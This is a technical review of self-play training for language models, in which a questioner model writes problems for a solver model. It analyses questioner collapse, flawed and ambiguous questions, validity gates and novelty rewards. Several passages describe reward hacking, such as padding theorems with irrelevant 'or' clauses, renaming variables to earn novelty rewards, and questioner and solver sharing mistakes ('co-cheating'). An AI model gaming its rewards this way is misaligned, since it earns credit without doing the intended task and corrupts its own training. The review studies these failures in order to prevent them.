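Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the questions have a difficulty of 0.4. The solver gets about 40% of them right, so they are slightly too hard and the questioner's update makes them easier. Training then raises the solver's ability to 1. It would get about 65% of the original questions right, so they are now too easy and the questioner's update was in the wrong direction. Fan and colleagues prove that a small update of this kind always lowers the questioner's reward in the next round if the questions' difficulty is between the solver's old and new abilities.

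That condition matters because at a difficulty of 1.5, the questions would have been too hard for both versions of the solver, and making them easier would have been right in both rounds. The theorem also covers a single update, whereas R-Zero's questioner is updated five times against the new solver before it writes the next training set. The proof shows that an update can be out of date, but it doesn't show that difficulty will keep swinging.

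The swings in Fan and colleagues' reproduction of R-Zero fit their account. They also note that accuracy averaged only about 44% when they matched questioners with solvers, below the 50% target. But R-Zero targets 50% agreement, and accuracy is lower than agreement whenever the majority answer is wrong.

A changing solver does not necessarily cause swings in question difficulty. R-Diverse also rewards its questioner based on the current solver, yet its questions became steadily harder. Its first-round solver scored 55.0%, 50.5%, 47.5%, 43.5% and 41.0% on the five successive question sets. Each set was also close to the target difficulty, since the solver that the questioner had trained against got between 47.0% and 50.5% right. R-Diverse and R-Zero used different answer keys, but the contrast suggests that something besides the changing solver contributed to R-Zero's swings.

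Fan and colleagues' model has no problem families, so it cannot explain a loss of variety directly. But the hopeful argument relies on the same changes in reward that they regard as a source of instability. Their method trains the questioner against a fixed solver. This gives the questioner a stable target, but the reward for a family no longer falls when the solver being trained masters it, so something else has to push the questioner toward other families.

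### Harder questions with nothing new to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that suitable difficulty is not enough for lasting improvement, because the amount of learnable information in the generated data also has to increase from round to round.

They define learnable information relative to an observer, which is a model with limited size and computing time. Among all the models *P* within those limits, they choose the one that minimises

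length of *P* + average of log(1 / *P*(*X*))

where *X* is the generated data. The length of the best model is the data's epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure that Dineen and colleagues also applied to R-Zero's questions. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

A thousand "multiply, then add" problems share a short rule and differ mostly in arbitrary constants and names. Another thousand would add more constants but hardly any structure. Asking for later terms could lower the pass rate and still add very little structure, whereas a set of circle problems would introduce new rules. Liu and colleagues argue more generally that a curriculum can become harder while still drawing on similar structures.

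They estimate epiplexity by training an observer on the data, measuring how much its prediction error on each piece of text falls from first encounter to the end of training, and adding up these drops. In self-play on Absolute Zero's three kinds of code task, the estimate fluctuated sharply instead of rising. They report that the solver also got worse and that the questioner's problem patterns collapsed.

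This fits their condition but does not show that the condition is necessary, which would take a comparison with runs in which learnable information kept rising. The estimate also depends on the observer. In another experiment, it rose and then fell as the observer got larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is new and not yet widely validated, and that some learnable structure may not help with the task.

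Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure that compares each round only with the one before. They train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then subtract its average error on that round from its average error on the next. If the small model fitted the earlier round perfectly, this difference would equal the KL divergence between the rounds plus the change in entropy. In their R-Zero run, the difference reached zero in round three. The solver's accuracy peaked in round four and began to decline in round nine.

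Comparing only adjacent rounds misses cycling. Suppose the questioner writes 80% sequences, 10% arrangements and 10% circles in one round, then swaps the shares of sequences and arrangements in the next. The gain computed from the families alone is 0.8 ln 8 − 0.1 ln 8, or about 1.46. Swapping back produces the same gain, so a questioner that alternated forever would appear to offer something new every round.

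In the actual run, the gain stayed near zero after round three, which is weak evidence that R-Zero was not making large shifts between problem families. The measure averages over every word fragment in the questions and answers, so a change of family might barely affect it.

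## How flawed questions become the favoured type

A question can earn a high difficulty reward because it is hard or because something is wrong with it. The reward depends only on how the solver's answers divide, and a flawed question can divide them just as a hard one does. Here are two invented examples:

- Five people put their hats in a box, and each takes one out. In how many ways can everyone end up with someone else's hat?
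- In how many ways can a coach split six players into two teams of three?

The first question has one right answer, 44, which the solver gives in six of its ten attempts. Its other four answers are 96, the number of ways for one particular person to get the wrong hat. The second question is ambiguous because the teams may or may not be distinct. There are 20 ways to choose a red team and a blue team, but 10 ways to form two unnamed teams. The solver answers 10 six times and 20 four times. Both questions have an agreement rate of 0.6, so both receive a difficulty reward of 0.4 in R-Zero and pass its filter.

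The solver can learn a method for the hat question, after which its answers agree on 44, or on 265 if there are six hats. When the agreement rate reaches 0.9, the reward has fallen to 0.1. No method settles the team question. Training on its pseudo-label makes the solver more likely to answer 10, but if the next question is about dividing eight books into two piles of four, the majority answer may be 70, which treats the piles as distinct, rather than 35. The two updates favour opposite readings, so the solver's answers stay divided. If the majority usually favoured one reading, the solver could settle on it, but it would have learned a convention rather than any mathematics.

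The kind of flaw that earns the most depends on how the reward is calculated. If a question is gibberish and all ten answers differ, the agreement rate is 0.1 and R-Zero's questioner earns only 0.1. It earns more for a question that seems sound enough to produce two or three competing answers. If the reward is instead 1 minus the pass rate, with no exception for a pass rate of zero, the questioner earns the most for a question that nobody can answer. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as a critical flaw of ordinary self-play. Wrong answer keys have a similar effect. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) found flawed reference answers for only a small fraction of questions, but they had a very large effect on measured difficulty.

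A questioner's output can become less correct, with flawed questions and wrong answer keys, and it can also become less varied, which is questioner collapse. The two problems occur together in R-Zero, so they are easy to confuse.

### An audit of R-Zero's questions

Li, Huang and colleagues also measured correctness in the paper where they counted problem families. For each of five rounds, they drew 200 questions at random from everything R-Zero's questioner wrote, and GPT-5.6-Sol judged whether each question was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop. The share was higher in round ten, at 49.0%.

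R-Zero's agreement filter can remove gibberish, but by round five it was making the training set worse. Only 27.64% of the questions that passed it in that round were valid, a smaller share than before filtering. The two shares imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

Invalid questions passed the filter more often than valid ones, which helps explain why flawed questions spread. The filter keeps only questions whose difficulty reward would be at least 0.2, so invalid questions were also more likely to earn a substantial reward. Validity could fall even if the reward didn't favour flawed questions, because a small model that tries to write harder problems will probably make more mistakes.

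Ambiguity accounts for less than a quarter of the flaws. Li, Huang and colleagues sampled equally from the solver's training sets in the first five rounds and sorted the 1,317 invalid questions by type:

| Flaw | Share of invalid questions |
|---|---|
| Contradictory conditions | 28.9% |
| No solution | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | 23.9% |
| Missing information | 13.7% |
| Poorly formed question | 5.5% |
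| Other | 0.5% |

A solver that always gives an answer has to ignore at least one condition in a contradictory question. Different attempts may ignore different conditions, which would also lead to different answers.

To test whether these flaws harm the solver, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions contained the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were invalid in the first version. In the second, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible. The two solvers did about equally well early on. By the end, the solver trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks, while the other averaged 46.54, barely above the untrained model's 46.17.

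The repairs kept each question's topic, so a difference in variety probably does not explain the gap. However, the model that made the repairs was much stronger than the solver and may have improved the questions in other ways, such as making them clearer. The comparison also seems to use one run of each version.

A valid question can still have a wrong pseudo-label. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pseudo-label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% in R-Zero, and from 72% to 61% over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images. Li, Huang and colleagues followed R-Zero for ten rounds and checked the majority answers to valid questions only. R-Zero and their revised loop, R-Quest, began with similar accuracy. By round ten, 54.69% of R-Quest's majority answers were correct, compared with 2.06% of R-Zero's (about two of the 98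 valid questions in the sample). Since 49.0% of R-Zero's questions were valid, about 1% of its output was both valid and correctly labelled.

The solver kept some mathematical ability, since it still averaged 34.60 on the benchmarks. The scoring gave no credit for missing answers, which may explain some of the gap. The remaining valid questions may also have been unusually hard for it.

### R-Quest's validity gate

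R-Quest adds a validity gate, which lets the solver reject a question instead of answering it. Before self-play begins, the solver trains for 15 GRPO steps on 1,943 of R-Zero's questions, 59% of them invalid. It earns a reward of 1 for correctly answering a valid question or for answering "INVALID" to an invalid one, and it loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question. That penalty lowers the average reward for rejecting every question from 0.59 to 0.38.

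During self-play, the solver first answers each new question nine times, with instructions to check whether the question makes sense and not to reject it merely for being difficult. If more than half of the answers are "INVALID", the questioner receives a negative reward:

reward = ½ − share of "INVALID" answers

Otherwise the solver answers ten more times under ordinary instructions, and the questioner earns the usual difficulty reward if the question also passes a novelty check. If six of the nine answers reject the team question, its reward falls from 0.4 to about −0.17. If only two reject the hat question, it can still earn 0.4. The same vote keeps rejected questions out of the solver's training set. A tenth of that set comes from the original examples of valid and invalid questions, so that the solver keeps its ability to recognise flaws.

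In R-Quest, 88.0% of the questions were valid in round one, and the share stayed between 94.5% and 97.5% from round four to round ten. When Li, Huang and colleagues used a frozen model to judge validity, the best mathematics average over five rounds was 49.93, compared with 51.64 when the solver being trained was the judge.

The gate still makes many mistakes. In a test on 297 held-out questions, the round-ten solver rejected 86.36% of the invalid ones but accepted only about 59.5% of the valid ones. The second figure is calculated from its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which was 72.93%. The test used a single answer per question, so a vote of nine could give somewhat different results. The questioner can write more questions to replace those the gate wrongly rejects, but if the solver tends to reject certain kinds of valid question, the gate could itself narrow the training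 set.

GPT-5.6-Sol also labelled the examples that taught the solver to reject questions, and later judged the validity of R-Quest's output. Any flaw that this model tends to miss could therefore get past both the solver and the validity check.

A computer can check some problems exactly. In VHG, the system that Lai and colleagues built, the questioner writes an indefinite integral together with its solution, and a program checks the solution by differentiating it. The questioner earns 1 minus the solver's pass rate if the check succeeds, and nothing if it fails. It learned mainly to write valid integrals first, and harder ones later. In the first 50 steps, the share of valid integrals rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, while the solver's pass rate on them rose from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, the valid share had reached 75.5% and the pass rate had fallen to 17.6%.

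A set of problems can pass an exact validity check and still contain many duplicates. A sample of 249 valid integrals from the first of VHG's three training iterations contained only 102 distinct ones. This doesn't show that training caused the repetition, because Lai and colleagues generated ten integrals from each starting problem, which makes repeats more likely.

### Sound theorems that teach little

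Theorem proving in Lean shows more clearly that correctness and variety are separate problems. A theorem needs no answer key, and the questioner gets no reward for one that the solver cannot prove. Even so, when Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the quality judge in Self-Guided Self-Play, the questioner began writing long "or" statements.

A statement joined by "or" is true if any of its parts is true. Suppose the theorem is that, for every whole number *n*, either *n*² + *n* is even, or *n* is prime, or *n* + 7 is a square. The theorem is true because the first part always is. The solver only has to prove that part, but it must first identify it, and each irrelevant part gives it another chance to pursue the wrong one. The questioner can therefore lower the pass rate by adding parts, without any new mathematics.

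The Guide's scoring rules block this method by giving zero to any theorem whose conclusion joins two or three unrelated claims with "or", however relevant the theorem is otherwise. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rules after reading theorems from a long test run and identifying their flaws. With the Guide in place, the share of "or" theorems stayed close to that of the source set. This is partly a direct result of the rule, and a questioner might still pad theorems in ways the rules don't cover.

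The measurements show a questioner concentrating on one type of output even though every proof receives the correct score. They track the form of the conclusions rather than problem families, so they don't show how many kinds of mathematics the theorems covered.

### Seven ways to train, with and without a gate

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a validity gate with that of the reward. As in Absolute Zero, a single model (Qwen3-4B-Base) writes Python programs and predicts their output. The gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in the required format can enter training, even if the program crashes.

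The researchers also varied which answers they used to calculate each reward. The solver was rewarded either for matching the program's true output or for agreement, measured as the share of the 16 answers in its group that matched its own. The questioner's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the output the questioner had claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations. Each valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number, which rules out ambiguous outputs. The last two columns of the table give accuracy after training. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the artificial language.

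| Questioner's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
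| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Every Python run learned with the gate on and collapsed with it off, for two different reasons. One is that a solver trained on agreement can settle on a shared wrong answer. If all 16 answers are 0 when the true output is 14, each earns the maximum reward and has an advantage of zero, so the reward does not push the solver away from the wrong answer. In the two Python runs that trained the solver on agreement, the gap between its agreement reward and its true accuracy reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps with the gate off. Pu and colleagues found that the gap stayed near zero with the gate on.

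A solver that trains on true outputs cannot earn a reward that way, but some Python programs have no single true output. A program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order each time, so the solver can reason correctly and still fail to match the recorded result. As such programs fill the training set, the reward becomes uninformative. This cannot happen in the artificial language, where solvers trained on true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. Solvers trained on agreement got worse in both languages, so ambiguous Python outputs can't be the only cause of collapse.

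Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate, not the reward, determines whether self-play is stable. Their Python results support this, although they did not test the gate with a solver trained on true outputs and a questioner scored on claimed ones. The gate also executes each program, which brings outside information into the loop even when both rewards ignore the true output. R-Zero has no equivalent way to check a written mathematics question, and R-Quest's gate relies on the solver's own judgment. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of an accurate gate than for the value of gates in general.

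### How true answers can speed up a collapse

The last two rows of the table differ only in the questioner's reward. In Python, the solver collapsed sooner when that reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a questioner with access to true outputs concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver most easily reaches a consensus, whether or not it is right.

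They did not test this explanation separately, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. Another explanation may lie in the rewards. Suppose 12 of the solver's 16 answers to a program are the same wrong number and the other four are right. The solver's accuracy is 25%, so the questioner earns 0.75, while the agreement reward trains the solver to give the wrong number more often. If the 12 matching answers are right and the other four are wrong, the questioner earns only 0.25. A questioner with access to the correct answers therefore earns more from programs on which training makes the solver worse.

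The effect may not extend beyond Python. In the artificial language, the solver ended at 38% when the questioner's reward used true outputs and at 18% when it used claimed ones. These are final scores rather than speeds, but they are not evidence that access to true outputs did extra harm.

### A gate that leaks

Real gates let some flawed questions through. To study this, Pu and colleagues gave each program that failed the check a probability ε, the leak rate, of being admitted anyway. They tried seven leak rates from 0 to 1, always with a solver trained on agreement and a questioner scored on its claimed outputs.

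With a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training programs rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy at predicting the outputs of test programs fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a leak rate of 0.20, but only 0.4% at 0.40. The training data can therefore deteriorate well before the solver's test accuracy does.

A broader average over several tests fell below its starting value of 31.3% only when the leak rate reached 0.70. But nearly all the benefit of training had already gone at a leak rate of 0.40, where the average was 32.9%, compared with 61.9% with no leak.

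The share of flawed programs in the training set depends on both the leak rate and how often the questioner's programs fail the check. If nine out of ten programs failed, a leak rate of 0.05 would admit 4.5 flawed programs for every 10 sound ones. The point of collapse therefore also depends on the failure rate, and 0.40 is not a general threshold.

Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for the first 150 steps, followed by a leak rate of 0.05. The solver kept pace with the strict-gate run until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for the strict-gate run. They conclude that relaxing the gate does not help even after training has stabilised. However, a run with the same leak rate from the first step had a late accuracy of 66.8%. It is odd for a later leak to do so much more harm, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

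A strict gate also leaves the solver with few new problems to learn from. Late in the run without leaks, only about 0.7% of the questioner's proposals entered the training set, which is about one new problem per step at 8 prompts per step and 16 proposals per prompt. In the run where both rewards used true outputs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems arrived. It then learned more slowly until about step 440 as it reused stored problems, and hardly at all after that.

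Pu and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the questioner's limited capacity to produce novel problems. Leak rates up to 0.20 did not raise the share of proposals admitted, so they think the supply was limited mainly by the requirement that problems suit the solver's ability, not by the validity check. They did not count problem families, so a loss of variety could explain the shortage, but so could varied programs that are too easy or too hard.

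### Mistakes that the questioner and solver share

A wrong answer can also pass from the questioner to the solver and then raise the questioner's reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, found this in *Dr. Zero* (2026), a self-play system for agents that answer questions by searching for information. In the version they studied, the questioner reads a source document and writes both a question and its answer. The solver then answers five times without seeing that answer. If *k* of the five match it, the questioner earns

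reward = (5 − *k*) / 4 for *k* from 1 to 4, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a document describes a bridge that was designed in 1923 and opened in 1932. The questioner asks when the bridge opened and wrongly gives 1923 as the answer. If none of the solver's five answers match, the questioner earns nothing. But suppose the solver has already trained on a question with the same mistake, and one of its answers is now 1923. The questioner then earns 1, the highest possible reward, because the single match makes the flawed question look ideally hard.

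Chen, Li and colleagues call this pattern co-cheating, though they don't mean that the models intend to coordinate. After training, they measured it by having a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, work out the right answers from the source documents. Between rounds one and three, the share of the solver's answers that matched a wrong answer from the questioner rose from 0.4% to 6.1% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.3% to 8.8% for a 9-billion-parameter one. In round three, 71.0% of the smaller solver's answers matched the questioner's, but only 66.9% were right. For the larger solver, the figures were 75.2% and 68.9%. GPT-6 Astra could not determine the right answer in about 14% of cases.

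Checking answers more carefully helped only a little. The researchers had the same model answer each question three times with the source document and three times without it, and kept a question only if the two majority answers matched. Shared mistakes in round three fell to 5.7% for the smaller model and 7.2% for the larger one. *Search Self-play* (2025) uses a related check, in which the solver must recover the answer from the documents the questioner found, without searching for more.

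CrossFit, the more effective remedy, divides the source documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scores only questions about documents in the other group, so it has never trained on the questioner's answers about those documents. Shared mistakes fell to 3.0% and 3.7%. Average accuracy on seven search benchmarks rose to 48.8% and 51.2%, compared with 40.0% and 42.8% for the original loop.

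Those runs also produced different questions, so the researchers gave the same 3,000 saved questions to solvers with different training histories. When the evaluating solver had not trained on the same documents, shared mistakes fell from 5.8% to 0.4% for the smaller model and from 7.3% to 0.1% for the larger one. Splitting individual questions at random reduced them only to 5.0% and 6.2%, because questions from one document could land in both groups. This is strong evidence that the mistakes return through training on the same sources. But the original loop still improved the solvers by nearly two points over three rounds, so co-cheating slowed their progress but did not reverse it.

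### How flaws and repetition feed each other

In R-Zero, flawed questions and repeated ones overlap a great deal. By round five, about 72% of the solver's training questions were invalid, and 69.0% belonged to the five largest problem families. At least 41% must therefore have been both, so at least about 60% of the questions in those families were flawed. These minimums are approximate because the two figures come from separate samples of the training set.

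Flaws could help a family of questions take over because the solver never masters flawed questions. The hat question loses most of its reward once the solver learns the method. But if training leaves the solver's answers split on the team question, its reward stays at 0.4, and the questioner continues to be rewarded for writing similar ones. The overlap in R-Zero is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since the largest families would contain many invalid questions even if flaws were spread evenly. A better test would track whether families with a higher share of flawed questions grow faster between rounds.

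Repetition can also make answer keys worse. In a varied training set, the solver's wrong pseudo-labels come from many different mistakes, which may partly cancel out. If fifty problems share one construction, the majority answer may contain the same mistake on all of them. Each update then makes the solver more confident in the wrong method, and it supplies more wrong pseudo-labels in the next round. The replay experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues supports a similar process, since keeping all of a document's questions away from the evaluating solver removed most of the shared mistakes. That experiment grouped questions by document rather than by problem family, so the equivalent test for R-Zero would hold out whole families.

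## Rewarding questions for being new

When one problem family earns a questioner the most reward, training doesn't push it toward other families unless repetition lowers that reward. Many proposed remedies for questioner collapse therefore use a novelty reward, which is a bonus for unfamiliar questions or a penalty for familiar ones. These remedies differ mainly in what they compare. Some compare the wording of two questions, while others compare the questions' embeddings, the solver's internal representations of them, or programs that solve them. One uses a language model to judge whether two questions are the same exercise.

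### How a penalty changes the optimum

R-Zero's repetition penalty groups the questions in a batch by shared wording, then lowers each question's reward by its cluster's share of the batch:

reward = difficulty reward − cluster size / batch size

In the earlier example of ten problem families, one earns a difficulty reward of 0.50 and the other nine earn 0.45. Without a penalty, the best family's advantage is 0.05 at any share, so it eventually takes over. With the penalty, if the clusters match the families exactly, the best family's questions earn 0.50 − *p* and the others' earn 0.45 − *q*, where *p* is the best family's share and *q* is the share of each of the others. The best family now earns less as it grows, and it stops growing when the two rewards are equal. Since *p* + 9*q* = 1, this happens at *p* = 14.5% and *q* = 9.5%, which makes the effective number of families 9.9 instead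 of 1. (With the doubled difficulty reward in Huang and colleagues' formula, *p* is the 19% given earlier.)

The penalty works only if the clusters match the families. Li, Huang and colleagues found R-Zero's largest family spread over 22 clusters. If the best family in the example splits evenly across 22 clusters, each of its questions loses only *p*/22. Even when the family fills the whole batch, the penalty is 0.045 and its questions still earn 0.455. A question from any other family would lose almost nothing to the penalty but earn only 0.45. The best family therefore takes over completely, as it would with no penalty.

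GRPO can produce this splitting without any special mechanism. Within the best family, questions that share fewer words with the rest of the batch receive slightly higher rewards, so the update makes both the family and varied wording more likely.

Comparing the wording also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the batch size. Li, He and colleagues call this step CPU-intensive and replaced it in R-Diverse.

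*J-Zero* kept the word-overlap penalty and still improved through ten rounds. Its questioner writes open-ended tasks as well as mathematics, and a judge model scores the solver's answers. The questioner earns 1 minus the average score, minus the cluster penalty, with a minimum of zero for a well-formed task. A version with a frozen judge levelled off after about three rounds, and the paper credits the later gains to training the judge alongside the other two models. It does not test the penalty separately, so the results do not show whether a penalty on wording is enough.

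The instruction to J-Zero's questioner may also help. It lists eight kinds of task, including writing, advice and coding. The questioner must draw on all of them and keep reasoning and mathematics to about one request in six. R-Zero's instruction names several fields of mathematics but does not call for a balance among them.

### Edit distance and surprise in Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues tried two diversity rewards in Absolute Zero and found that neither significantly changed performance. One used edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. A new program received a larger reward if its average edit distance from the example programs in the prompt was larger.

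The second rewarded surprising inputs and outputs. It kept a record of those the solver had already dealt with and paid

surprise reward = 1 − *p*

where *p* is the share of past cases with the same input or output.

The questioner can satisfy both rewards without writing a new kind of problem. Renaming every variable in a program increases its edit distance from the original but doesn't change what it computes. In the program that adds up the even numbers in a list, replacing the input [3, 4, 10] with [3, 4, 48610] changes the output from 14 to 48,614. Neither the input nor the output is likely to have appeared before, so the surprise reward is close to 1, but the solver still only has to add up the even numbers.

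This could explain why the rewards did not help, but Zhao and colleagues report only how the rewards affected performance. The programs may have stayed just as repetitive or become more varied without improving the solver.

The examples in the prompt, along with the instruction to write something different from them, may already provide some of the variety that a novelty reward is meant to produce. Absolute Zero draws these examples uniformly from its store of past programs. When Zhao and colleagues favoured recent programs instead, they saw signs of a possible collapse. A likely reason is that recent programs reflect what the questioner currently tends to write, so using them as examples reinforces that tendency. Uniform sampling keeps older programs among the examples.

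### Blocking words at random

Dineen and colleagues propose vocabulary dropout to keep the questions varied. It blocks a random part of the questioner's vocabulary while the questioner writes, and it doesn't compare questions with each other. Suppose each word fragment has a 10% chance of being blocked, and a question the model often writes uses 30 different fragments. The questioner can write that question unchanged only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the time. Otherwise it has to use a different fragment wherever one is blocked.

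This method needs no extra model, memory or pairwise comparisons. It also leaves the reward unchanged, so a single problem family can still have the highest expected reward. Blocking "remainder" might lead the questioner to a geometry problem, or to "what is left over after dividing by 7". The method makes it harder for the questioner to settle on fixed wording, but its effect on problem families depends on how easily the questioner can reword the same exercise.

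### Distance from every earlier question

Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSIR*, reward questions whose meaning differs from anything in a growing pool. One model plays both roles. The pool starts with a single problem, "What is 1+1?", and every well-formed problem that the questioner writes joins it. The questioner sees one problem from the pool each time it writes, and the diversity score for a new problem is

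diversity score = 1 − similarity to the nearest problem in the pool

where similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two texts. An exact copy scores 0, even if the original dates from the start of training.

Kwan and colleagues tested the diversity score on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained. Before OpenSIR training, it averaged 25.58 on seven mathematics benchmarks. OpenSIR raised the average to 29.57, but without the score it reached only 26.84, so about two-thirds of the gain disappeared. The average on three general reasoning benchmarks fell from 17.02 to 14.52. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, which makes a lucky run a less likely explanation.

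The generated problems covered 5,914 distinct mathematical concepts with the diversity score and 3,328 without it. The questioner lists up to three concepts with each problem, so if the count relies on those labels, some of the increase could come from new names for old concepts. Human annotators also labelled the topics of 50 problems from each of several training stages, and the range of topics widened. Some widening was likely even without the diversity score because the pool began with one trivial sum, but that doesn't affect the comparison of concept counts with and without the score.

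A questioner can raise its diversity score by changing the story of a familiar problem, if the change moves the embedding far enough, or by writing something odd that has no good answer. OpenSIR adds the diversity score to separate scores for solvability, solution length and format. A problem gets nothing for solvability if the solver's agreement rate is below 0.5 or above 0.9, but it keeps its diversity score. A contradictory question about an unusual subject could therefore still earn a fair amount of reward.

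Kwan and colleagues did not test such questions directly, but they lowered the minimum agreement rate. They then had GPT-5 answer 300 problems from each version and counted how often its majority answer matched OpenSIR's reference answer.

| Minimum agreement rate | Reference answers that match GPT-5's | Solver's mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 29.57 |
| 0.3 | 52.3% | 27.81 |
| 0.1 | 42.3% | 25.97 |

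With the lowest limit, the solver did little better than the untrained model. The diversity score did not make up for worse questions and answer keys.

The score also becomes less useful as the pool fills. Because only the nearest problem in the pool counts, a new problem can get the same score whether the pool holds one problem from its family or a thousand. Once the pool contains a problem from every family the questioner can generate, the score does little to favor the rare ones. Kwan and colleagues report that performance eventually levels off and suggest that longer training may need stronger exploration.

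### Prism's map of topics

Prism counts how often the questioner has visited each part of mathematics. Mishra embeds the training problems in the MATH collection and divides them into 128 clusters before self-play begins. Each generated question goes to the nearest cluster, and the questioner receives

reward = difficulty gate × (1 + 5 × exp(−*n*/*n̄*))

Here *n* is a running count of questions in that cluster, and *n̄* is the average count over all clusters. After each batch, Prism multiplies the old counts by 0.99 and adds 0.01 for each new question. The counts carry over between rounds, but older questions gradually count for less.

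The difficulty gate is 1 when the solver's agreement rate is 0.75. It falls to 0.375 at a rate of 0.5 and to 0.625 at 0.9, and it is zero below 0.5 or above 0.9. The second factor is 6 for an empty cluster, 2.84 for a cluster with the average count, and 1.03 for one with five times the average. In the ten-family example, if each family has its own cluster, the other 118 clusters stay empty, and the families' difficulty rewards replace the gate, then a family with 10% of the questions has about 13 times the average count and almost no bonus. The best family would grow to about 73% of the questions. The other nine would then have about 3% each, which is rare enough for their bonus to stop its growth.

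The reward multiplies a difficulty factor by a rarity factor, so a question that is far too easy or too hard gets no reward, however rare its topic. Within the permitted range of difficulty, rarity can affect the reward more than difficulty does. A question with an agreement rate of 0.5 in an empty cluster gets 0.375 × 6 = 2.25, while one with the ideal agreement rate in a crowded cluster gets only 1.03.

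Adding rewards sometimes works better than multiplying them. Zhao and colleagues tried four ways of combining extra rewards with Absolute Zero's main reward, and simple addition gave the most stable runs. They suggest that adding the rewards may produce less variance.

Prism's questions covered the map much more evenly than R-Zero's. The effective numbers below come from the entropies that Mishra reports.

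| Questioner | Clusters with any questions | Effective number of clusters | Share of the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

Embedding and sorting the questions added 2.4 minutes to a round that otherwise took 145 minutes, an increase of 1.7%.

Prism's solver scored 61.25 on AMC, a set of American high-school competition problems, and 56.62 on the undergraduate-level Minerva Math. These scores are 3.98 and 3.68 points above those Mishra gives for R-Zero. That baseline is questionable because Mishra reports re-running R-Zero under the same conditions as Prism, yet the R-Zero scores on five benchmarks, including these two, match those in the R-Diverse paper to two decimal places. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely.

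If the baseline scores come from the R-Diverse paper, some of the gain could come from extra training, because Mishra's solver trains for 20 steps per round, compared with 15 in the R-Diverse experiments. In Mishra's own test, the topic reward without the solver restart raised the MATH-500 score by less than one point.

The size of the rarity bonus also seems to matter. MATH-500 accuracy was 78.32% with a weight of 1, 79.80% with 3, 81.02% with 5 (the value in the formula) and 78.80% with 8. Mishra suggests that at a weight of 8 the questioner favors obscure clusters and writes worse questions as a result. This is plausible, but the drop from the best score is about 11 problems out of 500, and MATH-500 does not measure the quality of the questioner's questions.

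The fixed map has other weaknesses. The questioner could write one exercise for each of the 128 clusters and repeat the set indefinitely, and Prism would score this as ideal coverage because the counts would stay balanced. The questioner could also add a triangle to the story of a sequence problem, which might move the embedding into a geometry cluster without changing the mathematics. Conversely, a new kind of problem gets almost no bonus if the nearest existing cluster is already crowded.

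Mishra uses the same map to reward the questioner and to measure its coverage, so some of the improvement in the table comes directly from training on that measure. Mishra acknowledges this and suggests checking the result with a different embedding model or a measure that does not use embeddings. Mishra also notes that Prism's training is not strictly free of outside data, because the map depends on problems that people wrote. Prism does not give those problems to the solver, but it uses them to determine which parts of mathematics count as neglected.

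### The solver's own representations

Two questions can have similar texts but make different demands on the solver. A method called OCNR (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the solver's internal representations of the questions. Li, Huang and colleagues re-implemented it from the published description. They run each question through the solver and average its final-layer activations, which gives a list of numbers like an embedding. They then train a small detector to distinguish questions the solver trained on from held-out questions. The questioner gets a bonus, weighted at 0.3, for questions that the detector classifies as unlike those already used.

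One advantage is that the representations change as the solver learns, whereas Prism's map stays fixed. The method also needs no separate embedding model. Its main drawback is that Li, Huang and colleagues had to generate 20,000 candidate questions per round instead of 10,000. In their re-run, the method improved only slightly on R-Zero.

The detector measures distance from a single centre. If the used questions are mostly about sequences and circles, the centre may lie between the two groups. A new kind of problem near the centre would look familiar, while a sequence problem at the edge of its group could look new.

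Another difficulty is that the detector updates only once per round, so a family's novelty bonus does not fall during the round as the questioner writes more questions from it. The expected reward is then linear again, and the best choice within a round is still a single family. The next update makes that family less attractive, but the questioner could move to another and return later. Rewards that depend only on past rounds therefore need a second term that responds to repetition within the current batch.

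### R-Diverse's memory of solution programs

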